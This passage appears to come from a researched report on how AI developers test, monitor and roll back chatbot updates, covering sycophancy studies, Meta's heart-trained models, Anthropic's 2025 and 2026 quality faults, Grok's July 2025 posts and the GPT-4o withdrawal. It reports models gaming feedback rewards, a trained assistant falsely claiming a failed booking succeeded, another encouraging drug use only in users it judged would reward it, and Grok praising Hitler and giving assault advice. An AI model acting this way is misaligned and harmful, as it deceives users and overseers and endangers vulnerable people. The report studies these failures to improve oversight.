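Some evidence suggests that users can find flattery excessive. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They found affirming replies warmer than critical ones, but in most situations perceived warmth fell once the replies became sycophantic. This fits the public reaction to HH, which answered a mocking question about a "soggy cereal cafe" by saying the idea "has potential". A less sycophantic version might have drawn few complaints and stayed in use for months.

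Evidence from real traffic is consistent with the experiments. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations with user feedback, those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is only a correlation, and people who leave feedback may be unusual, but the ratings come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

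### Training on the signal that judges the launch

OpenAI used thumbs ratings to train the April update and as one of the measures in its A/B tests. If a model learns in training that flattery earns a thumbs-up, the A/B test will count the flattery as an improvement. The test result then doesn't independently confirm the training result, because both have the same source of error.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows how this happens. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. For ten earlier models not trained on this signal, its scores correlated closely (0.95) with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. The researchers concluded that the scores would be useful for release decisions. They then used the same reward model to train two new versions and gave each at least a million live prompts.

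The version with more emphasis on hearts got 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because goodbyes had often earned hearts in the training data. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still chatting. A milder version got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which overstates the result even for the milder version. The paper gives better practical advice when it recommends using the heart score to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

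Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found more worrying behaviour in simulations, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. One trained model learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Another played a therapist to simulated users, only 2% of whom would reward harmful encouragement. It learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them in habits such as drug use, while giving everyone else sound advice.

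An A/B test could easily miss this. Suppose the new version raises the thumbs-up rate from 10% to 20% among those 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate goes from 10% to 10.2%, which looks like a slight improvement.

The usual remedies did not work reliably either. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed bad conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures and instead tried to talk users out of booking. These results show that a team needs some tests that it never uses for training. They cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in a real service, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour.

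### Why developers should still listen to users

Without user feedback, a developer must rely on its own staff and on paid raters who follow its instructions, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgments may not match what ordinary users care about. Developers can also be wrong about what is good for people. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's help. Those who had the accuracy-first version did not produce detectably better emails than the others. A company that made its model blunter on principle might annoy its customers for no benefit, at least in simple tasks like this one.

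Negative feedback seems to be more useful than positive feedback. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Irvine and colleagues got a similar result when they trained their second model on star ratings. Training it to favour replies worth at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but training it to favour four-star replies made no clear difference. A team can therefore use low ratings to find conversations worth reading, and be more sceptical of high ratings.

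Strong feelings about a model are harder to interpret. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, Fortune reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people, and that many were protesting its successor's colder personality. They may have become dependent on a flattering model, or the new one may have been worse for their purposes. OpenAI would have to ask them and, with their permission, look at their conversations to find out which.

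### A better set of measures

**Sycophancy tests.** A team can run these offline on the old and new versions before any user is involved. It needs several, because a model can be sycophantic in one way and not in another. Naveed and Fain's results for four published tests show this:

| Test | Accuracy-first | Default | Told to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states an opinion, and the model's answer matches it (50% would be neutral) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
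| The user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, and the model ends up with the right one | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Each side of a conflict tells its story, and the model finds neither at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| The user says "I really like" a piece of work, and the model's feedback becomes more positive (50% would be neutral) | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

On the second test, the default model did far better than the version told to agree, but on the last test it was slightly more sycophantic. A team that ran only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion. The team should also test long conversations and accounts with stored memories.

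Grading the conversations an A/B test already produces is a better check than ratings. OpenAI could have taken a few thousand conversations from each group, hidden which version produced them, and had graders look for unearned praise and needless attempts to prolong the chat. Model Behavior's complaint about HH was specific enough to serve as the grading instructions.

Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate was higher for personal topics such as relationships, so a team should sample those topics more heavily. Language models can do most of the grading, but in the 2024 simulations they often missed subtle manipulation like the booking assistant's, so people should also read some of the conversations, including some that users rated highly.

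**Guardrail metrics.** A guardrail metric needs a limit that the team writes down before the test, and a version that crosses it fails regardless of gains elsewhere. If Meta had added up the changes in its more heavily trained version, the 28% gain in hearts would have outweighed the 16% loss in helpfulness. If it had required that helpfulness fall by at most 2%, both new versions would have failed. Good candidates for a chat assistant are factual errors, sycophancy in graded samples, missing safety warnings and the share of users who spend many hours a day in conversation. The limit should apply to vulnerable groups as well as to the average. To avoid frequent false alarms, a team should reserve strict limits for harms that would change its decision.

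**Delayed outcomes.** The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is a good model for measuring delayed outcomes. Some weeks later, a provider could ask a random sample of users on each version whether they had acted on the assistant's advice, whether they regretted it and how they were getting on with other people. The answers would come too late to help the provider decide whether to begin a rollout, but it could use them to decide whether to keep the new version.

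Before the April update, OpenAI and researchers at MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply chat more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat more use as success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study prompted a proposal to suggest breaks during very long sessions. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later.

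Expert testers notice faults that nobody has a measure for yet, but their judgment can also be wrong. A sensible rule would be to stop the launch when a tester objects in writing, until somebody outside the product team has investigated the objection. For HH, the investigation might have taken a few days of grading a sample of conversations.

For the update with shorter answers, the hypothetical company could combine these measures as follows:

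| Measure | When the result arrives | The company stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers under pressure | Before the canary | The new version does worse than the current one or last year's |
| Expert testers' objections | Before the canary, and at each later step | An objection has no answer |
| Missing drug warnings in graded conversations | During the A/B test | The rate exceeds the written limit |
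| Users' ratings and choices | During the A/B test | Users do not prefer the shorter answers |
| Regret about following advice | After three weeks or more | It is more common on the new version |

User approval is still one of the measures, because the company has no reason to launch shorter answers that people dislike. But high approval can't make up for a bad result on any of the others.

### What OpenAI and others have adopted

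In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had already begun work on such tests and sped it up. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI has since adopted other measures on the list. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In 2026 it included emotional reliance among the behaviours it forecasts by replaying conversations, and in the safety tests for its voice model GPT-Live. It also used a guardrail metric in June 2025, when it withdrew an o4-mini snapshot after a rise in flagged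 content.

Outside evidence also suggests that the product improved. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

It is harder to tell whether expert testers can now stop a launch. OpenAI promised to give their judgment more weight, which would matter most when they disagreed with a good A/B result, but the company has not described such a case since HH.

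The commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. To check that claim, it would need to measure how its most frequent users are doing.

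## Finding a fault during the rollout

Some harms, such as regret about following an assistant's advice, take weeks to measure. During the rollout, engineers also need signals that respond within minutes or hours, and a way to find out which change caused a bad result.

How fast a team finds a fault depends largely on whether software can count it. On 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and the failure rate reached about 10%. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later and resolved the problem in about two hours. In August 2025, a fault that only made some of Claude's answers worse lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

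### What to watch on live traffic

These response times are rough estimates for a service with millions of users:

| Signal | How soon it responds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and response times | Seconds to minutes | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Failed tool calls | Minutes to hours | Calls that succeed but do the wrong thing |
| Refusals | Minutes to hours | Whether the model was right to refuse |
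| Retries and rephrased requests | Hours | People who give up or accept a bad answer |
| Complaints and low ratings | Hours to weeks | Most problems, because few users report them |
| A model's grades for sampled conversations | Hours to days | Faults that the grading instructions leave out |
| Whether users keep the work | Days to weeks | Bad work that nobody checks |

Tool errors need sorting before they are useful. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool that runs several companies' models, sorts them. Cursor treats any error of an unknown type as a bug and sends an alert when such errors pass a fixed limit. Other errors, such as a model trying to read a file that does not exist, are normal in small numbers. Models make these mistakes at different rates, so the alert depends on the usual rate for that tool and that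 model. A new model has no usual rate yet, so during a rollout the team has to compare its errors with those of the control group.

Cursor also measures how much of the agent's code remains in the user's project after set periods, and has a language model read the user's next message. A user who moves on to another feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error message probably isn't. Cursor uses these live measures to catch changes that score well with an offline grader but work badly for developers.

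Code that leaked from Anthropic in March 2026 showed that Claude Code detects annoyance by searching prompts for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. Futurism reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the count appears on a dashboard. The search takes almost no compute and lets Anthropic compare releases, but it misses polite users and does not show what annoyed the others. It also misses problems in automated jobs, where no user is typing reactions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who warned that in such jobs a drop in quality stays hidden "until 3 tasks downstream".

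Automated grading can cover conversations that nobody complains about. Its main weakness is that live requests come without correct answers to grade against, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists among the drawbacks of monitoring. The grader can only apply its instructions, so people need to check some of its grades and read some conversations themselves. Anthropic recommends reading conversations weekly, but daily would be better during a rollout that reaches everyone in two weeks.

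### Limits on reading conversations

Reading the conversation is often the quickest way to understand a complaint, but users have good reason to keep their chats private from a provider's staff. Anthropic's internal rules restrict when engineers can read them, especially if the user has not reported a problem. In 2025 these rules kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

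Anthropic's *Data usage* describes what the company receives from Claude Code. Routine measurements of speed and reliability contain no code or file paths. When a user rates a session, Anthropic gets only the rating, though it may then ask for permission to see the transcript. A user who sends a report with the feedback command shares the whole conversation, including code. Engineers therefore see the most detail from people willing to share their work, and probably much less from those with confidential projects.

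Customers who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services send even less data. Routine measurements and error reports are normally off for them, but the rating survey is on, so Anthropic could learn that their sessions had got worse but not why.

A team that deletes conversations immediately also cannot go back and grade them. In June 2026, to detect misuse, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for organisations whose conversations had previously not been stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, but businesses still objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that by September the company was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without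 storage, and planned a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud account.

A provider can get around some of these limits by having a model grade conversations as they arrive and showing staff only the totals for each version. If a total rises, staff can ask affected users for permission to look further. The provider should also restrict what else it does with the grades. In response to the swear-word count, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies can reuse such signals in ways that users neither expect nor agree to.

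### September 2025: three serving faults

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In August 2025 three faults in the serving software overlapped:

| Fault | When it affected Anthropic's own service | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August to early September | Sonnet 4 |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4, and until 28 August Opus 4 and 4.1 |
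| A compiler bug interfered with the choice of words on TPUs | 25 or 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept a million tokens at once. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests rose from 0.8% to a peak of 16% after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread traffic among its servers. The share peaked at only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

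Anthropic's first public description gave little idea of the scale. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a September notice saying that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had produced worse output. This was fair as a share of requests for most of the month, but it understated the effect on users, because misrouting affected about 30% of Claude Code users.

A workaround for a different problem had hidden the compiler bug for months. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token, because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug in a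 fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, and it could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

Sonnet 4 users could have encountered two of these faults at the end of August, and perhaps all three. Engineers fixed the output corruption on 2 September, but misrouting continued, so a correct repair would not have ended the complaints about Sonnet 4. Only the routing fault affected Bedrock customers. Anthropic found that symptoms and their rates varied by platform, so the problem looked like random decline and did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change because it seemed routine.

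Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray character may correct it and still pass the test, even though the user saw the error. Anthropic had identified all three causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

### Spring 2026: three changes to Claude Code

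The next year's complaints came from changes to the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and internal tests had found medium much faster and only slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and after more complaints it restored the old default on 7 April. The tests may well have measured the trade-off between speed and intelligence correctly, but Anthropic misjudged which one users would prefer. An A/B test of the two defaults might have shown this.

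From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally keeps so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. Claude Code also caches recently processed text so that it doesn't have to process a long conversation again for every message. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to drop old reasoning once at that point to reduce the processing needed to resume. The bug caused reasoning to be dropped at every later turn as well, which also prevented Claude Code from reusing the cached text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

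The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, and this change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

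Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. In a note on Anthropic's report, Willison estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 open at the time. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session could never trigger this bug. Counting cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed it without anyone reading a conversation. Cursor already uses cache hits as a live measure.

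From 16 to 20 April, an instruction in Anthropic's prompt limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic introduced it on the same day as Opus 4.7, a wordier model, so comparing complaints before and after that day would have mixed the effects of the model and the prompt. Engineers later separated these effects by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and rerunning evaluations. The evaluations showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, which led Anthropic to withdraw the instruction.

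Small differences like this are easy to miss. If the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, detecting it would take about 3,800 attempts with each prompt, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but a single run of a few hundred tasks could still easily show no difference.

The first two changes were both active from 26 March to 7 April, so restoring the reasoning effort could not have satisfied everyone. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so a user who found Claude Code poor in March, better for a few days and then poor again was probably right each time. One user's audit of thousands of session files described symptoms that fit the three causes.

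Lower reasoning effort and shorter replies also improve the figures that are easiest to monitor, such as response time and token count. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. A team under that pressure should test a cost-saving change at least as carefully as a new feature, because the team's dashboard will tend to show the change as an improvement.

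### Tracing complaints to a change

The most useful preparation is to record, for each request, the model snapshot, the prompt and harness versions, the reasoning setting, the serving software, the hardware and any experiments in progress. None of this requires reading what the user wrote.

Suppose a faulty server handles 0.8% of the hypothetical company's conversations, and the share of those that get a thumbs-down rises from 2% to 10%. The share across the whole service rises only to 2.06%, a change that ordinary daily variation could easily hide. Even without that variation, detecting the change would take about 760,000 conversations from before the fault and as many from after. If the company knows which server handled each conversation, it needs only about 135 from the faulty server and 135 from a healthy one. The faulty server will have handled that many by the time the whole service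 has handled about 17,000.

OpenAI investigated user complaints about its coding agent Codex in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a new feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it. They also checked whether hourly user retention varied with factors such as software version, operating system and server cluster. They found no single large cause, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. They also traced replies that switched language mid-sentence to a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

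Changing one thing at a time makes such comparisons easier to interpret. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. OpenAI's Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn functions on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes.

A company that releases changes every day may be unable to wait for each test to finish, but it can test several at once by assigning each change to users independently at random. If a random half of users get lower reasoning effort and a separately chosen random half get a new prompt, there will be four roughly equal groups. Suppose complaints run at 2.0% with neither change, 3.0% with lower effort, 2.4% with the new prompt and 3.4% with both. Lower effort then adds 1.0 percentage points with either prompt, and the new prompt adds 0.4 at either effort level.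 If the rate with both were 5.0%, the two changes would be doing extra harm in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its changes in April 2025.

Comparing the new version with a control group on the old version is better than comparing it with last week's results, because outside events should affect both groups about equally. But the change must not affect the control group. A fault in the system that directs traffic can affect both versions, in which case comparing them won't reveal it.

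Staff should use the same version as customers, on the kinds of computers customers use. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the public setup but still missed a fault that had been in the public version since 1 October. Codex user johnzfitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex was deleting settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software. The programs still ran, but one test calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault affected only certain computer setups and remained until johnzfitch traced it in January 2026.

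When engineers suspect a prompt, they should remove lines from the complete prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did, instead of adding the new line to an old prompt. Anthropic's word limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line alone might not have revealed the problem. Removing single lines can also miss a fault if either of two lines is enough to cause it, because the other line remains. Testing the removal of every pair would solve this, but a 20-line prompt has 190 pairs.

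### Did the first remedies fall short?

Anthropic promised different remedies after each episode:

| Problem | Promised in September 2025 | Promised in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations missed the decline | More sensitive evaluations, run continuously on live systems | Broad evaluations for each model at every prompt change, and continued removal of single lines |
| Engineers struggled to reproduce complaints | Better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy | More staff on the exact public version |
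| Checks let a faulty change through | Tests for unexpected characters | Better automated code review and easier audits of prompts |
| A change spread too fast | No new measure | Soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence |

Anthropic has some evidence that the new code review works. When it gave Opus 4.7 the faulty caching code and the related code repositories, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one known fault, and Anthropic does not mention how many false alarms the review would raise.

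The 2026 faults were of a new kind, and most of the 2025 remedies addressed a different part of the system. Evaluations that call the model directly would have missed these faults, because the model and its servers were working normally. Anthropic could confirm this immediately, whereas it had needed weeks to find the serving faults of 2025. The earlier remedies may have helped, but confirming that a system works is also easier than finding a fault in it.

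In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Six months later, early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and evaluations and staff use again failed to reproduce them at first. Anthropic's promise to monitor quality on live systems should have covered Claude Code as customers used it, including sessions resumed after a break.

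The April remedies are closer to what was needed, particularly the gradual rollouts. But neither report mentions keeping a control group on the old version, which would have been the most direct way to check users' claims that Claude had got worse.

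## Rolling back and counting the harm already done

Once staff have confirmed a fault, they can patch the system prompt, switch off a feature, send risky requests to another model or restore the old version. They often need two of these, a quick one to limit the harm and a slower one to remove the fault.

### Choosing a remedy

These times are rough estimates for a large service that still has its old version ready to run:

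| Remedy | How soon it acts | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Other behaviour that the new wording affects |
| Switch off the feature | Minutes | Everything people were using the feature for |
| Send risky requests to another model | Minutes if a router exists, otherwise days | Requests that the router sends to the wrong model |
| Restore the old version | Minutes to a day | Improvements that came with the update |

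In April 2025 OpenAI patched ChatGPT's system prompt before restoring the old model. A patch is quick because the servers keep running the same weights, but it exposes every user to wording that nobody has had time to test. Even a well-tested prompt can do harm, as Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code did.

Switching off a feature works well if people can do without it. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, reports that Google Earth's AI feature lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool from Meta lasted a week. Sycophancy can't be switched off this way, because it can affect any answer.

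If the hypothetical company's shorter answers leave out drug warnings, it could send questions about medicines to the old model and keep using the new one for everything else. But the router that sorts the questions can also fail. GPT-5 launched with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025). The day after the launch, Sam Altman wrote that the router had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

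Rolling back helps only if the team restores the component that caused the problem. Older weights would not have fixed Claude Code's lost reasoning, because the bug was in the harness. A team should therefore keep the previous weights, prompt, harness and serving software, and be able to restore each one separately. It also needs enough servers to run the old version, and the old version must be able to read any data the new one has stored.

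The team then has to decide when to try again. In the framework that Sadeghian and colleagues tested on simpler prediction models, this depends on why the rollback happened. If corrupted input data caused it, the system trains no replacement until the data is clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model was merely worse, the system also waits, but it can cut the wait short in an emergency. By the same logic, if a badly weighted thumbs-up signal made a chatbot sycophantic, the provider should correct the weighting before training another candidate.

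### A simple estimate of harm

For each step of a rollout, the team multiplies the number of people on the new version by the extra harm per person per day and by the number of days. It then adds up the steps:

H = N₁ × r × t₁ + N₂ × r × t₂ + …

N is the number of people exposed at a step, and t is the time they spend at that step, including the time it takes to fix the fault. The added rate, r, is the rate of harm under the new version minus the rate under a sound one.

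Suppose an update causes two extra harmful answers a day per 100,000 users. Staff notice after three days and take a fourth to roll it back. On the slow ramp, 1% of the hypothetical company's ten million users have the update for all four days. On the fast ramp, half of all users have it on the first day and everyone has it from the second.

| Day | Users, slow ramp | Extra harmful answers | Users, fast ramp | Extra harmful answers |
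|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2 | 5 million | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 | 10 million | 200 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 2 | 10 million | 200 |
| 4, during the rollback | 100,000 | 2 | 10 million | 200 |
| Total | | 8 | | 700 |

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the slow ramp, because staff are unlikely to notice six bad answers as soon as they would notice 500. Suppose instead that they notice only after 100 extra harmful answers. The fast ramp reaches that number at the end of the first day, and the day of the rollback adds 200, for a total of 300. If the slow ramp spends three days at 1% and two at 5% before moving to 25%, it reaches 100 about halfway through the seventh day. The day of the rollback, still at 25%, adds 50, for a total of 150.

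The slow ramp now halves the harm instead of cutting it by 99%, and all of that reduction occurs during the repair. How much a slow ramp protects people therefore depends on whether staff can recognise the fault from a few cases. On the fast ramp, a prompt patch that halved the rate of harmful answers within an hour would prevent nearly 100 of the 200 expected during the rollback.

The hardest number to find is r. A team can estimate it by grading a sample of conversations from each version, but only if the baseline version is sound. The formula also treats all users as equally vulnerable, so a team should make separate estimates for groups such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis.

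### How long real faults lasted

Two of the cases below involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. In the earlier case, an employee got around xAI's code review and changed Grok, which then brought false claims about crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations. Grok seemed normal again the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

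| Case | Time to notice | Time from noticing to a fix | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days | All of ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users |
| Grok's unauthorised change, May 2025 | Unknown | About a day after users' reports | People who tagged Grok on X, and their readers |
| Grok's faulty update, July 2025 | Overnight | More than 3 hours to switch it off | People who tagged Grok on X, and their readers |
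| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | 24 days until complaints jumped | About 6 days | About 30% of Claude Code users |
| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, August 2025 | Hours | 1 day to promise a remedy, 5 to restore access for all paying users | Most ChatGPT users |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, spring 2026 | Unknown | 15 days from release to fix | Sessions resumed after an hour's break |

The public noticed the offensive posts and the missing model almost at once. Misrouting, which made answers only somewhat worse, lasted much longer.

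### Grok in July 2025

In June 2025, Musk publicly criticised one of Grok's answers about political violence. On 6 July, new instructions appeared in Grok's published system prompt, including one not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, as Saeedy (2025) reports in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplied Grok's instructions. The change accidentally added outdated instructions, including ones to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human". The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, and assaulting him. Stancil said there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

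Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its staff saw the problem that morning. They switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 pm, according to an unofficial copy of the full statement on the site *Groks instructies*. Grok therefore kept posting for more than three hours after staff knew something was wrong. Switching off the replies at once would have been better, because X could easily do without them and every one was public.

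Engineers then tested the added lines and blamed three of them, including the one about tone, which had led Grok to continue hateful threads in the same tone. They deleted the added instructions and simulated the posts that had set off the bad replies to confirm that the fault was gone. xAI found that the language model itself was not the cause, so restoring older weights would not have helped.

The harm may have lasted longer than the 16 hours that xAI gave. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who blamed prompts from "a few days ago" and noted that Grok had already used one antisemitic catchphrase hundreds of times. On the night of 8 July, xAI also removed the published line about politically incorrect claims, which was not among the three lines it blamed. In its statement, xAI described extensive testing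 before releases but did not explain how this change got past it.

A canary release would have limited this harm less than it usually does. Even if only 1% of users had been able to get replies from the faulty version, anyone on X could have read those replies, so the N in the estimate should count readers.

After the shutdown, xAI worked to delete the posts (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025), but other people had already copied the "MechaHitler" name. A week later, xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the joke from the results. The company had to change the prompt again (explanation quoted in Willison, 2025).

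### Taking GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less flattering and better at challenging delusions, so the change probably made ChatGPT safer for some people. But GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

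Protests began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so these percentages cannot represent ChatGPT users in general. The distress extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese comment from someone who had cried all morning over losing "a friend of my heart".

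Altman promised on 8 August that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and by 12 August OpenAI had restored it for all paying users, but not for free users. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that he admitted the abrupt removal was "a mistake".

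*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about the new model, but this is too simple for some of the posts Lai collected. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow", a practical complaint that someone could make about any work tool. Some complaints about GPT-5's intelligence may also have been about the broken router.

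OpenAI released a new model, introduced a router and removed the old model all at once. An A/B test of GPT-5 would not have predicted the distress over losing GPT-4o if test users could still switch back to it. To learn how a withdrawal affects people, a company has to withdraw the model from a small group first, with notice, and ask them about it. It should be ready to restore access quickly.

Restoring GPT-4o also gave people back a model with known problems. Altman later said that some users "really love" it and that it was harming others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

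The final withdrawal was more orderly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model partly to give users time to move their work, and that newer models now let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm. More than 20,000 people still signed petitions against the change. Two weeks' notice was better than none, but hardly "plenty" for someone who had relied on the model for over a year. OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use understates demand for GPT-4o if it includes free users, who could not choose the model.

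### Whether sycophantic versions injured people

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These reports are good evidence that severe crises occurred and that ChatGPT sometimes made dangerous statements during them, but they cannot show how common such crises were or how many would have happened without ChatGPT.

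HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was live for only about five days, so people can also easily overstate its effects.

| Period in 2025 | Default model | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier versions of GPT-4o, including GG from late March | Emails to Altman in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe |
| 24–29 April | HH, first for some users and then for all | Flattery and dangerous encouragement in published conversations |
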